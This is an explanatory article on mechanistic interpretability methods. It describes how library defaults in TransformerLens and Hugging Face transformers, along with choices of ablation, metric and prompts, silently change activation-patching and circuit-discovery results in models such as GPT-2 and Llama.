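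The benefit of this step is less clear than that of folding. *further comments* says, "Why is removing this dimension useful? I have no idea!" The step also doesn't suit Llama and many other recent models, which use RMSNorm, a variant of LayerNorm that needs less computation and doesn't subtract the mean. The mean does affect the output of these models, and TransformerLens's instructions tell developers to fold in only the scale.

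The old loader also moved each attention head's value bias, a fixed vector the head adds to the information it copies, into the bias of the whole layer. It could do this because a head's attention always sums to 1, so the vector makes the same contribution whatever the text is.

This changes the result of ablating a head by setting its output to zero. If a head adds 1.5 to the logit difference between "Mary" and "John", and 0.5 of that comes from the constant, zeroing the original head directly removes 1.5. Zeroing the processed head removes only 1.0, because the constant has been moved out of the head. Replacing the head's output with its average gives the same answer in both versions, since the average contains the constant if the head does. The choice between zero and an average has larger consequences than this, but the effect of zeroing a head still depends partly on how the model was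 loaded.

### Centring the output matrix

The last step applies to the matrix that turns the final stream into logits. The loader subtracts the average of all the tokens' output vectors from each of them, so that the logits always have a mean of zero. With a vocabulary of three tokens and logits of 5, 3 and 1, the mean is 3:

| | Token A | Token B | Token C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original logit | 5 | 3 | 1 |
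| Centred logit | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Probability in both cases | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |

The probabilities are identical because they depend only on the gaps between logits, and the gap between A and B is 2 in both rows. But a researcher who tracks only token A's logit would report 5 with one version and 2 with the other.

Without centring, a head that adds 10 to every logit in the vocabulary would top a list of the heads that most increase the logit for "Mary", even though it has no influence on what the model predicts. Centring prevents this by reducing the head's contribution to 0.

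Nanda's IOI notebook for TransformerLens turns centring on, so the logits it prints (18.09 for "Mary" and 15.35 for "John") are centred. Someone who loads GPT-2 small with its original weights will probably get different values for both, but the difference between them should still be 2.74.

### Which analyses are safe

The same algebra shows which measurements depend on the loader:

| Measurement | Original and processed weights agree? |
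|---|---|
| Probabilities and prediction error | Yes |
| Difference between two logits | Yes |
| Attention patterns | Yes |
| Patching a whole activation, scored by probability or logit difference | Yes |
| Replacing a head's output with its average, scored the same way | Yes |
| Setting one head's output to zero | Not always, because of the value bias |
| Logit of a single token | No |
| Length or cosine similarity of stream vectors | No |
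| Vector between LayerNorm and the next layer | No |
| Multiplying the stream by the output matrix by hand | No, unless the code also applies LayerNorm's learned scale and shift |

Measuring logit differences, as the field usually does, therefore protects many of its results, including most standard patching experiments. Probes and sparse autoencoders are at greater risk. If someone trains one on activations from processed weights and someone else applies it to activations from the original weights, its inputs will have shifted, but the code will normally run without an error.

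### An old notebook with the new loader

Version 3 of TransformerLens leaves model weights unchanged by default, which its migration guide calls "the biggest behavioral change". The old loader ran the library's own copy of each model's code, and Larson calls any departure from the original "a latent source of bugs". The new loader runs and attaches hooks to the original code from Hugging Face, the company whose transformers library most researchers use to load open models.

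An unedited old notebook still gives the same results, because version 3 includes the old loader with its old defaults. Problems can arise if somebody follows the advice to modernise but replaces only the line that loads the model. The old hook names still work, as do the commands for running the model and saving its activations, so the notebook can run without an error. Its patching results should be the same as before, but its direct logit attribution, which calculates how much each head adds to the final logits, may be wrong.

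The toy example shows that the result can have the wrong sign. Let (3, 4) now be the output vector for "Mary" minus the one for "John". After LayerNorm's first two steps the stream is (1, −1), and an old notebook multiplies this by whatever output weights the library supplies. The old loader supplied folded weights, equivalent to (6, 2), which give a contribution of 6 − 2 = 4 in favour of "Mary". The new loader supplies (3, 4), which gives 3 − 4 = −1, a contribution in favour of "John". The model is the same in both cases, but the second calculation omits the learned scale, which the old loader had folded into the weights.

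One extra command, *enable_compatibility_mode*, restores the old processing. Users can also detect the problem by adding up the contributions of all the parts, including the biases. The sum should equal the model's real logit difference, but without the scale it generally won't.

People who had thought about these settings will probably notice the change more easily than people who hadn't. Nanda's IOI notebook sets the processing options explicitly in the old load command. The new command no longer takes those options, so pasting them in should produce an error that leads the user to the migration guide. A notebook that relied on the defaults has no options to trigger that error.

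Even the compatibility command doesn't exactly reproduce the IOI notebook's setup. The notebook also turns on an experimental option that rearranges the numbers inside each attention head without changing what the head does. Both the old loader and the compatibility command leave this option off by default. Patching a whole head gives the same result with or without the option, but an individual number in the head's value vector means something different when the option is on.

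Users can also make the opposite mistake by leaving folding on, as it is by default, when they use the tuned lens. According to the Tuned Lens tutorial, the lens applies the final LayerNorm itself. With folded weights, it would apply the learned scale twice.

Staying with the old loader avoids all this for now, but TransformerLens' *Special Cases* warns that the next major version will remove it. The old loader also gets less testing than the new one, which has a test suite that compares each supported type of model with the Hugging Face original. TransformerLens' *Contributing* says the developers have suspended the old loader's acceptance tests because of a fault in the test system, and changes to its internals are now "essentially untested at the acceptance level".

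### When a layer's output changed form

Researchers who use Hugging Face's code directly instead of TransformerLens also depend on choices they didn't make. For years, each layer of a Llama or Qwen model returned a tuple, an ordered list of items. The first item was a tensor, a block of numbers containing the residual stream for every prompt, and interpretability code extracted it with `output[0]`. From version 4.54 of the transformers library, released in mid-2025, these layers return the tensor itself, so `output[0]` selects only the first prompt's residual stream. Dumas reports that this change caused "silent bugs in many interpretability experiments".

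The bugs were silent because `output[0]` is also a valid instruction for a tensor. It then means the first slice, and the slices of this tensor are prompts. Suppose a researcher runs 8 prompts of 15 tokens each through a model whose stream has 4,096 numbers per token. She adds a steering vector (a fixed vector meant to push the model towards some behaviour) to everything in `output[0]`, and on every prompt it raises her score by 4 points:

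| | Layer returns a tuple | Layer returns a tensor |
|---|---|---|
| 8 prompts: what the code edits | All 8 × 15 × 4,096 numbers | The first prompt's 15 × 4,096 numbers |
| 8 prompts: average effect | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| 1 prompt: what the code edits | All 15 × 4,096 numbers | All 15 × 4,096 numbers |
| 1 prompt: average effect | 4.0 | 4.0 |

After the update, the code adds the vector to only the first of the eight prompts, so the average effect is 4 / 8 = 0.5. She might reasonably conclude that steering at this layer hardly works. If she suspects a bug and tries a single prompt, she gets the correct effect of 4.0, because the first prompt is the whole batch. The test doesn't reveal the bug, so she may blame the other seven prompts.

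Repeating the experiment at every layer might not reveal the mistake either, because all the effects shrink by roughly the same factor and the plot keeps a plausible shape. But each point now depends on one prompt instead of eight, so the plot is less reliable than it looks.

Some code would have failed more noticeably. Code often goes on to take the last entry along the second axis of the extracted block. With the tuple, this gives a vector of 4,096 numbers for the final token of each of the 8 prompts. With the tensor, it gives only the last of the 4,096 numbers at each of the first prompt's 15 tokens. That line still runs, but a probe built for vectors of length 4,096 would then raise an error.

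Two easy tests catch the silent version of this error. One is to run at least two prompts and check that the intervention changes both. The other is to count the axes of the extracted block, which should have three (prompt, token and position in the vector) even when there is only one prompt.

Researchers probably would not have foreseen the problem from the release notes. The notes, *pypi transformers 4.54.0*, list six breaking changes, none of which concerns the form of a layer's output. A separate section on code clean-ups describes moving the code for optional outputs, such as attention patterns, out of the models' main calculation. This is probably related, since a layer that no longer has to return optional outputs doesn't need a tuple. The change didn't affect people who only wanted the model's predictions, who are most of the library's users. Version 5, released in January 2026, was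 the library's first major release in five years and brought further incompatible changes, according to *pypi transformers 5.0.0*.

### The token at the start

TransformerLens puts a start-of-text token before a prompt unless the model's configuration or the user turns this off. In GPT-2, this token normally marks a boundary between documents. Nanda explains in the IOI notebook that GPT-2 wasn't trained with it as an opening token, but that adding it often makes the model's behaviour more stable.

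The extra token at the front matters because attention heads tend to attend to the first position when their function doesn't apply to the text. In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel trace this tendency to an interaction between a learned bias in the heads, the first layer's processing of position, and how the heads match queries to keys. If the first position holds a real word, information about that word may be lost. With the extra token in front, these heads attend to a token that carries no content instead.

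The default also moves every word one place to the right. Counting from zero, the second "John" in "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" is at position 9 without the extra token and position 10 with it. A researcher who copies the number 10 from a TransformerLens notebook into code that doesn't add the token will patch "gave" instead. At the very start of the network, this patch has no effect because the clean and corrupted sentences both have "gave" at that position, so the second name would appear not to matter.

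The best default differs between models, and the developers have changed some defaults. Ecosyste.ms' *TransformerLensOrg/TransformerLens issues and pull requests* shows that they switched the extra token off for the BLOOM models and then for Qwen, around the end of 2024. TransformerLens' *Releases* lists the BLOOM change under version 2.9.0, so the same code gave BLOOM a different input before and after that update.

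The library also pads the shorter prompts in a batch, on the right by default, so the last position may hold padding instead of a prompt's final word. Nanda's IOI prompts avoid this problem because they are equal in length, but someone who reuses the code with other sentences might not.

### Constants and rounding

A library that reimplements a model also has to copy its constants. LayerNorm contains a tiny one, usually called epsilon, which prevents division by zero:

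*x₂ = x₁ / √(mean(x₁²) + ε)*

The old TransformerLens loader overwrites LayerNorm's epsilon, even when the user supplies a model that is already in memory. This makes practically no difference for ordinary models. But one version of GPT-2 works without LayerNorm, and its developer made it fit standard software by setting epsilon to a trillion and the learned scale to a million. Since the square root of a trillion is a million, the two cancel and the vector keeps its original size. If the loader replaces this epsilon with a tiny one, they no longer cancel. Users have to reset epsilon by hand after loading and check that the logits match the original model's.

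An error that large is easy to notice, but a model can still write sensible text when other constants are wrong. TransformerLens developers had to correct one that controls how Llama 3.1 represents the distance between words, and they fixed Llama's position encoding again in version 2.15.1, according to the library's release history. A user also reported that the library had Gemma 2's two types of attention layer in the wrong order, and the report was still open in February 2025. These were mistakes in the copied code more than choices of default, but users were just as unlikely to see them.

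Folding and centring leave the output unchanged in exact arithmetic, but computers store numbers to limited precision. Half precision, which saves memory, keeps only about three significant digits. In most models the resulting errors stay small, but mixture-of-experts models such as Mixtral can amplify them. These models send each token to the few subnetworks, called experts, that have the highest scores. If two experts score 0.4001 and 0.4000, a rounding error can reverse their order. The token then goes to a different expert, and the output may change substantially.

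When the TransformerLens developers tested Mixtral at half precision, the size of the logit errors, measured against the original model, had a standard deviation of about 0.002. That is negligible compared with the average IOI logit difference of 3.55 in GPT-2 small. But a few errors can be much larger even when the standard deviation is small, and those are likely to occur on the tokens that switched experts. The developers recommend skipping the weight processing or using higher precision.

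### Why shared defaults are still worth having

Without library defaults, every researcher would have to make these choices alone, and many would make them badly. Beginners can forget that LayerNorm comes between the stream and the next layer, which *further comments* describes as an easy way to "shoot yourself in the foot". The old loader's folding step made this mistake less harmful because the learned scale was already in the weights. A beginner who has never heard of heads resting on the first token also benefits from the extra token.

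Defaults also make results comparable. Two students who load GPT-2 small with the same version of the library and change nothing will get the same raw logits and vector lengths, even if neither has heard of centring. This holds only within the same version, so a paper that names the library without its version number doesn't give readers enough information to reproduce its measurements.

The reference page lists the settings with their formulas, and the migration guide shows old and new code side by side. Users have to suspect that a setting matters before they look it up, but these pages still describe the software in more detail than the methods section of a conference paper usually does.

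The best argument for shared code is that one correction reaches everyone who updates. When developers fixed BLOOM's start-of-text setting, its users didn't each have to find the problem. By contrast, after the transformers update, everyone who had written `output[0]` in their own scripts had to find and fix those lines themselves. An update can also change a result when the researcher's code hasn't changed. Updating is still better than leaving the error in place, provided the researcher recorded which version produced the original result.

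Newer libraries bring new defaults. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) is a toolkit for reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. It avoids rewriting weights and accepts layer outputs in several forms, so neither of the main problems described here should affect it. But one of the models it supports scores answers on 19 objectives, and by default the toolkit analyses the average of all 19. Someone interested in only one objective, such as honesty, has to know to select it.

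### What nnterp's tests can catch

Dumas's library nnterp deals with the tuple problem by always returning the tensor, whatever form the model uses. When it loads a model, it also checks array shapes, interventions, and whether skipping layers affects the rest of the network as it should. If the user has turned on attention probabilities, it checks at the same time that they add up to 1 for each token.

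The shape check tests for separate prompt, token and vector axes, so it would expose the 4.54 change even with a single prompt. Dumas reports that nnterp detected the change on the first day. This is good evidence for automatic checks, because a careful reader of the release notes could have missed the problem.

Dumas describes the tests as "sanity checks rather than formal correctness guarantees", and warns that subtle faults may remain in how the library identifies a model's parts or reads its attention. nnterp's *Model Validation & Testing* adds that a model might change its attention probabilities after the library reads them, so the numbers a researcher sees would not be exactly the ones the model uses. The page also says that nnterp can't guarantee perfect compatibility with Hugging Face. The project's introductory page, also by Dumas, promises it, but the more cautious statement is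 safer to rely on.

Users can weaken nnterp's tests without meaning to. Some tests don't run if the user postpones loading the weights. If the installed software is newer than the versions the developers tested, nnterp only displays a warning that suggests running the full tests by hand. None of the tests can detect whether a researcher has chosen the wrong token position or compared a centred logit with an uncentred one.

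A more demanding check is to run the same model in several libraries and compare the outputs. *Introducing* (Lin, 2026) describes doing this for more than 50 models while building interp-engine, a tool for the interpretability website Neuronpedia. The comparison found "multiple incorrect outputs in other engines", which the team helped to fix. The scripts are public, so other developers can repeat the comparison when a library or model changes.

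### Whether a published finding has changed

Nobody seems to have identified a published finding that changed because of one of these defaults. Dumas doesn't say which experiments the transformers update affected or how many, and Lin doesn't name the faulty libraries or any research that used their outputs.

One explanation is that there has been little damage. Many published patching results depend on logit differences or probabilities, which weight processing doesn't affect, and researchers may have caught the tuple bug before publishing. Another is that nobody has looked. A researcher who measured a steering effect of 0.5 instead of 4.0 would probably abandon the project or write a sentence saying the method didn't work, and neither would give anyone much reason to recheck the code.

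## How analysis choices copied from worked examples change conclusions

A notebook's author makes several choices that, unlike a library's defaults, are visible in the notebook: what to replace an activation with, how to score the result, which sentences to use and which model to study. Any of these choices can change which parts of the model appear to matter.

### What to put in place of an activation

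To remove a part's contribution, researchers overwrite its activation with something else. Suppose that on "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", an attention head outputs the single number 5. Of this, 2 signals that a name comes next, which is true of every IOI sentence. The other 3 signals that John is the repeated name, and would be −3 if Mary were. In this invented example, the four common kinds of ablation do different things:

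| Kind of ablation | What replaces the 5 | New value | What the head no longer signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | 0 | That a name comes next, and which name is repeated |
| Mean | The head's average output on sentences with three different names | 2 | Which name is repeated |
| Resample | The head's output on "..., Mary gave a drink to" | −1 | That John is the repeated name (it now signals Mary) |
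| Noise | The head's output after the researcher adds random numbers to the vector for the second "John" | Unpredictable | Hard to say |

Resample ablation is activation patching with corrupted activations. Heimersheim and Nanda consider mean ablation "slightly more principled" than zero ablation because zero has no special meaning in the model. The effect of zeroing a head can also depend on how the library processed the weights.

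*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) explains that zero ablation suits a researcher who wants the IOI circuit to include the components that make the model predict a name. Mean ablation suits one who takes that prediction for granted and wants to know how the model picks the right name.

Zhang and Nanda tested how much the choice of corruption matters in GPT-2 small. They corrupted the second "John" in 500 IOI prompts, either by replacing it with the other name or by adding noise, and then restored each head's clean output in turn. They counted a head as detected if its effect was two standard deviations from the average. When they scored the results by probability, each kind of corruption detected six of the 13 heads in the circuit's main groups, but the two lists had at most four heads in common. Replacing the name detected one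 of the three main name movers, and adding noise detected none.

Noise also made one early head look harmful, although Wang and colleagues had found that the head helps. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise gives the model inputs unlike anything it normally processes, which breaks the head's usual behaviour, so they recommend replacing words instead. In a test of factual recall in GPT-2 XL, a larger model, noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, two to five times as high as the one from replacing words. They don't conclude that the peak is an illusion. In some arithmetic tasks, replacing words gave the sharper result.

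### The metric and the sentences

Using probability as the metric can hide heads that push against the right answer. If the model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.02 on the corrupted sentence, restoring such a head can lower this by at most 0.02, which is easy to miss on a plot where other heads have effects of 0.3. The logit difference has no lower limit and might fall from −3 to −5. In their test with replaced names, Zhang and Nanda found one of the circuit's two main negative heads using probability and both using the logit difference.

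The corrupted sentence determines which parts of the model the experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda list several ways to corrupt an IOI sentence. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" changes both the recipient's name and its position, so patching finds parts that track either. Exchanging "John" and "Mary" throughout the sentence changes the recipient's name but not its position. Changing the second "John" to "Alice" means that no name occurs twice, so patching can find parts that detect repetition. A learner who only replaces "John" with "Mary" may miss a part that detects repetition without identifying the name, because both sentences repeat a name.

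Their guide recommends small changes while exploring, because they help narrow down what each part does. To confirm a circuit, it recommends using varied prompts that change everything the circuit is supposed to handle, and patching everything outside the circuit at once.

Many worked examples patch only one place at a time. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* calculates what this can miss in an idealised case. If x and y are the changes at two places, and the output is a polynomial of up to third degree in them, the polynomial has ten possible terms:

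*1, x, y, x², xy, y², x³, x²y, xy², y³*

The terms xy, x²y and xy² are zero whenever either change is zero, so patching one place at a time can't detect them. They are 3 of the 10 possible terms (30%). With five places, 40 of the 56 possible terms (71.4%) involve more than one place. These are percentages of possible terms, and a real model may not use most of the interactions.

### Seven studies and six choices

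Miller and colleagues identified six choices in any ablation test of a circuit:

1. How finely to divide the model, for example into layers, heads or neurons.
2. Whether to ablate whole parts, single connections between parts, or complete paths through the model.
3. What value to put in place of the original.
4. Whether to do this at every token or only at certain positions.
5. Whether to start from a clean run and damage it, or from a corrupted run and repair it.
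6. Whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it.

Their examples of each option multiply to 4 × 3 × 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 384 combinations, though some make little sense. They then compared seven studies from 2020 to 2023, including the gender-bias, ROME and IOI studies. The other four introduced ACDC, a program that searches for circuits automatically, or examined how models complete the documentation of Python functions, choose a later year, and recall which sport an athlete plays. No two of the seven made the same six choices:

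| Study | Divided into | Ablated | Replacement value | Positions | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender bias | Heads, neurons | Parts | Another run | All | Repair the circuit |
| ROME | Layers | Parts | Another run | Some | Repair the circuit |
| IOI | Heads | Parts (paths during the search) | Mean | Some | Damage everything else |
| ACDC | Heads, MLPs | Connections | Another run | All | Damage everything else |
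| Python documentation | Heads | Parts | Another run | All (some during the search) | Repair the circuit |
| Later year | Heads, MLPs | Paths | Another run | All | Damage everything else |
| Sports | Heads, MLPs | Paths | Another run | Some | Damage everything else |

Some of these differences are small. The last two studies differ only in the positions they ablated. The IOI study, which many learners reproduce, was the only one to use mean ablation.

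### How faithful the IOI circuit is

Wang and colleagues measured the faithfulness of their circuit by ablating everything outside it and calculating

*faithfulness = (circuit's logit difference / full model's logit difference) × 100%*

They reported 87%, which means the circuit alone produced an average logit difference of about 3.1, compared with 3.56 for the full model. A score above 100% means the circuit's average logit difference is larger than the full model's, and a negative score means the circuit gives the wrong name a higher logit than the right name, on average.

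Miller and colleagues tested the same circuit in different ways. Ablating connections instead of whole heads raised the score substantially. When they also kept the positions specified by the circuit, the median score was well over 100%. They find this concerning because this version of the test best matches the original hypothesis. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, and ablating at every position also lowered them. Some combinations of these choices gave scores below 0%. If the original team had started with one of those combinations, it would have had much less confidence in its circuit and might have included different connections.

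Even the order of averaging and dividing affects the score. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4.0 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3.0 and 1.5. Both pairs average 2.25, so dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 100%. Dividing for each prompt first gives 75% and 300%, which average 187.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. When Miller and colleagues divided first, the scores were substantially higher, and a few individual prompts had scores of tens of thousands of percent.

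Those extreme scores are probably less alarming than they look. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found that these scores usually occur when the full model barely distinguishes the two answers, so the formula divides by a number close to zero. When they measured the gap between circuit and model without dividing, it tended to be smaller on these prompts than on others. This explains the outliers, but not why mean and resample ablation give different scores on the same prompts, since the full model's logit difference is the same in both cases.

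Miller and colleagues also showed that the choice of ablation can determine which circuit is correct. They used tiny transformers compiled from programs rather than trained, so the correct circuit should be known in advance. One of these transformers outputs the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One of its connections carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. Resample ablation replaces this information with an identical copy, which makes the connection seem unnecessary, while zero ablation destroys it and makes the connection seem essential. The ACDC study had graded three search methods based on resampling against a list of the connections needed under zero ablation, and all three seemed to miss part of the circuit. When Miller and colleagues graded the methods against the list for resample ablation, adapting them where necessary to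 work on connections, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

### When two searches find different circuits

Researchers often compare circuits with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of connections that two circuits share by the number that appear in either:

*Jaccard index = shared connections / connections in at least one circuit*

Identical circuits score 1 and circuits with no connections in common score 0. Two circuits of 100 connections that share 16 have 100 + 100 − 16 = 184 distinct connections in total, so they score 16 / 184, or 0.087.

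*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* examines EAP-IG, a popular method for finding circuits. Patching every connection separately would take too long, so EAP-IG uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each one. It then combines each connection's scores over many prompts and keeps the highest-scoring connections. The researchers changed two settings when applying it to Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the task of choosing a later year. They combined scores with the median instead of the sum, and they replaced activations with ones from a corrupted prompt instead of a mean. The resulting circuit had a Jaccard index of only 0.086 with the original.

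The circuits had 10 and 28 connections, so a score of 0.086 means they shared three. Even if the larger circuit had contained all of the smaller one, the score would have been only 10 / 28, or 0.357, so part of the low score comes from the difference in size. Changing only the replacement value produced a 16-connection circuit with a score of 0.571, or 16 / 28, which means all its connections were also in the original circuit. The switch to the median changed the circuit much more.

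The two circuits reproduced the model's answers about equally well, with errors on 20% and 19% of prompts. On IOI, some settings produced circuits that shared only one connection, but this instability is less surprising because all the IOI circuits in this comparison disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts. On subject–verb agreement, where the model has to choose a singular or plural verb, the scores were much higher, from 0.531 to 0.960.

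The choice of prompts changed the circuits found even when the settings stayed the same. The researchers drew 100 new datasets at random from the original prompts, allowing repeats, and ran the search on each. The average Jaccard index was 0.561, equivalent to two 100-connection circuits sharing about 72 connections. With paraphrased prompts it was 0.799, but that average leaves out subject–verb agreement, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. The researchers tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if it averages above 0.8 in the random-redraw test. They used the EAP-IG library's defaults for any setting they weren't varying.

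Better estimates remove some of this instability. EAP-IG moves the input from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in K steps and multiplies the total change in an activation a by the average gradient. Wu and colleagues instead multiply each step's gradient by the change during that step:

*EAP-IG score = (total change in a) × (average gradient)*

*their score = sum over steps of (gradient × change in a during that step)*

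Suppose the activation rises from 0 to 3 to 4 in two steps, and the gradients for those steps are 4 and 0. EAP-IG multiplies the total change by the average gradient, which gives 4 × 2 = 8. The new method multiplies each step's change by that step's gradient, which gives 3 × 4 + 1 × 0 = 12. This is the true effect if the gradient stays constant during each step. Across different samples of prompts, the new method's circuits overlapped with each other at least as much as EAP-IG's did, and often more.

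### Samples, phrasings and tasks

Wu and colleagues had less success with differences in phrasing. They found a circuit for each of 1,000 subject–verb prompts in GPT-2 small. The sentence patterns fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. They report similar dependence on sentence patterns for IOI and the later-year task, and in Pythia-160M.

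This seems to conflict with the average of 0.799 for paraphrased prompts. One likely reason is that the 0.799 average comes from comparing circuits that each summarise a whole dataset, while Wu and colleagues compared circuits for single prompts. If a dataset mixes several patterns, an average circuit can be stable without describing how the model handles any one of them. A learner who copies eight IOI sentences with similar wording can't detect this problem.

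Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, checked whether circuits are consistent within a task and specific to it. They studied five models with two to four billion parameters on six tasks, including IOI, addition and science questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they kept the highest-scoring 10% of the model's parts. A task's circuit then consisted of the parts that appeared for at least half the prompts:

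| EAP-IG circuits made of | Share of a typical prompt's circuit that is also in the task's circuit | Extra accuracy lost by ablating a task's own circuit instead of another task's |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLPs | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Single neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

Circuits made of heads and MLPs were consistent across prompts but barely task-specific. Ablating the addition circuit, for example, would typically damage another task about as much as ablating that task's own circuit. Neuron circuits were much more task-specific, but few neurons recurred from prompt to prompt. Li and Subramani reached the same conclusions when they switched from zero to mean ablation.

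They also compared EAP-IG with a second search method, RelP, using circuits made of heads and MLPs. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an average Jaccard index of 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks averaged 0.56. Someone who copied the EAP-IG code for two unrelated tasks would therefore usually get more similar circuits than someone who tried both methods on one task. The high overlap between tasks comes mostly from MLPs, which probably do general work that every task needs, so finding the same MLPs in two circuits doesn't show that the tasks use the same algorithm.

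### Whether different circuits can do the same thing

Low overlap would matter less if the different circuits were equivalent descriptions of one mechanism. A model may have several routes that do the same job, and a search that removes connections one by one has to keep some and discard others. Small differences in the prompts could then change which routes it keeps.

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested this with a copying task, in which a model reads a sequence such as A B C D ... A B C and has to predict D. The researchers used tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to common, plus a mixed set. They ran ACDC three times for each condition in five Pythia models, which produced 75 circuits. Circuits from different bands had average Jaccard indices between 0.37 and 0.76, depending on the model, and overlapped slightly less than circuits from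 repeated searches within one band.

They then tested whether the differences affected what the circuits could do. They started with the connections common to all five conditions and added those that appeared for only one. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 0.756 on the band the extra connections came from and by 0.733 on the other bands:

*transfer efficiency = 0.733 / 0.756 = 97%*

If the extra connections had a function specific to rare words, they would have helped much less with common ones, but transfer efficiency was at least 81% in all five models. In all but the smallest model, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy that the common core lacked.

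To check that the test doesn't always find equivalence, the researchers also trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another. In the six models where separate ablations confirmed that the two rules used different parts of the model, connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other, with an average transfer efficiency of −6%. The test can therefore detect a real difference, at least in small models trained to follow two distinct rules.

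This is good evidence that low overlap alone doesn't show that a model uses two mechanisms. But the choice of ablation still matters. When Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated the test with mean ablation, transfer efficiency in the largest model fell from 97% to 66%. With zero ablation, the circuits in the three largest models barely worked. The researchers also found that leaving every outgoing connection of a selected part intact, as many studies do, raised the common core's accuracy by 22 to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. In the IOI test, by contrast, working with connections instead of whole parts had raised the score, so readers can't correct for this choice with a fixed adjustment.

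The paper also doesn't fully answer Wu and colleagues, because it varied how common the words were but kept the sentence pattern fixed, while they varied the pattern. In one case they describe, patching a circuit from one sentence, meant to encourage a plural verb, made the model favour a singular verb in another. A single case can't show how common this is, but it is hard to explain if both sentences use the same mechanism. The two later-year circuits that scored 0.086 have similar error rates, which fits a shared mechanism, but they could be making their errors on different prompts. Comparing their answers prompt by prompt would be a first step towards checking this.

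### What carries over from GPT-2 and IOI

According to Miller and colleagues, IOI is the most studied circuit in any language model. Beginners usually meet it in GPT-2 small, and learning on that model may give them too favourable an impression of the methods. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, circuits from GPT-2 small varied less than those from two versions of Llama 3.2, which have about a billion parameters and are still small by current standards.

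IOI is also unusual among tasks. When Li and Subramani ablated the neuron circuit for IOI, the models' accuracy on the task didn't change, although the neuron circuits for the other tasks were specific to those tasks. This result isn't surprising, because the original IOI circuit consists entirely of attention heads, but it makes IOI a poor test for methods that study other components. A researcher who had tested a neuron-based method only on IOI could have concluded that it didn't work.

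Whether a circuit transfers to another model depends on what "the same circuit" means. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) distinguishes five ways in which parts of two models may be similar. They may do the same job, occupy similar positions, develop at similar points in training, connect to other parts in similar ways, or correspond to similar geometric structures in the weights or activations.

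Trott compared how heads that attend to the previous token develop, and where they are located, in nine versions of each of four sizes of Pythia model. The versions had the same training data but different random starting weights. In all four sizes, these heads tended to emerge after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly two billion tokens, and a single curve explained 95% of the variation in their strength over training. Their positions were less consistent, as one would expect, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. The finding that models of this kind develop previous-token heads may therefore transfer, but a specific head number copied from a GPT-2 tutorial is useless in another model. Trott measured only where the heads attend, which doesn't establish what they contribute to the output.

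The evidence on IOI itself is mixed. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite one study that found consistent IOI circuits in Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, and another that found systematically different circuits for different IOI sentence patterns in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. The general strategy may carry over even if the details depend on the wording. These models are all far smaller than the leading commercial systems, so the results are weak evidence of whether those systems solve IOI in the same way.

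### Whether tutorials lead researchers astray

The evidence that results depend on analysis choices is strong, because several independent teams have found this dependence with different models, tasks and search methods. Showing that tutorials cause researchers to make poor choices requires different evidence that researchers copied a setting from a tutorial and that another setting would have worked better for them.

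The table of seven studies can't show whether researchers copy analysis choices from worked examples. If everyone had copied the same example, the studies would have made the same choices. But the gender-bias study predates Nanda's IOI notebook, and the notebook was based on the IOI study. Experienced researchers wrote most of the others, so the table also doesn't show what students do after finishing a course.

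The copying that researchers do document comes mainly from papers and their code. Both *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* and Wu and colleagues follow the experimental setup of the 2024 paper that introduced EAP-IG. Bayat Makou and colleagues used Miller and colleagues' library to run ACDC because the original code failed on Pythia models. Sharing a setup makes their results easier to compare, but it also lets a poor choice in an influential conference paper spread just as one in a notebook can.

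In the main IOI tutorial, the settings a beginner is most likely to copy are quite good:

| Choice | Nanda's IOI notebook | Wang and colleagues' faithfulness test | Zhang and Nanda's recommended setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement value | Activation from a sentence with the names swapped | Average over sentences with three names | Activation from a sentence with the names swapped |
| Metric | Logit difference | Logit difference | Logit difference |
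| Heads patched or ablated | One at a time | All those outside the circuit | One at a time |
| Positions | All | Those not in the circuit | All |
| Prompts | 8 | 15 sentence patterns with many names | 500 |

The notebook uses the replacement value and metric that Zhang and Nanda recommended a year later. A beginner who copied it in 2022 would have avoided using noise as the replacement value and probability as the metric, before the field had a systematic reason to distrust either. But the notebook uses few prompts, and it stops after showing how to find heads that seem important. A learner who also stops there hasn't tested whether those heads are enough to do the task.

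Other teaching materials simplify more. TransformerLens's main demonstration zeroes one head on a single sentence, which is a reasonable way to teach hooks but a poor model for an experiment. *PatchLens* uses one pair of prompts for its non-expert audience and explains that researchers normally test many layers, positions and pairs. ARENA's exercise includes path patching, which brings it closer to the original IOI study.

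The people who wrote the tutorials also wrote much of the advice on avoiding these mistakes, so it is unfair to call them careless about method. Nanda, for example, co-wrote both best-practice guides to patching. Because he also wrote the earlier notebook, its agreement with the guides is not fully independent evidence for their advice, though Zhang and Nanda did support their advice with experiments.

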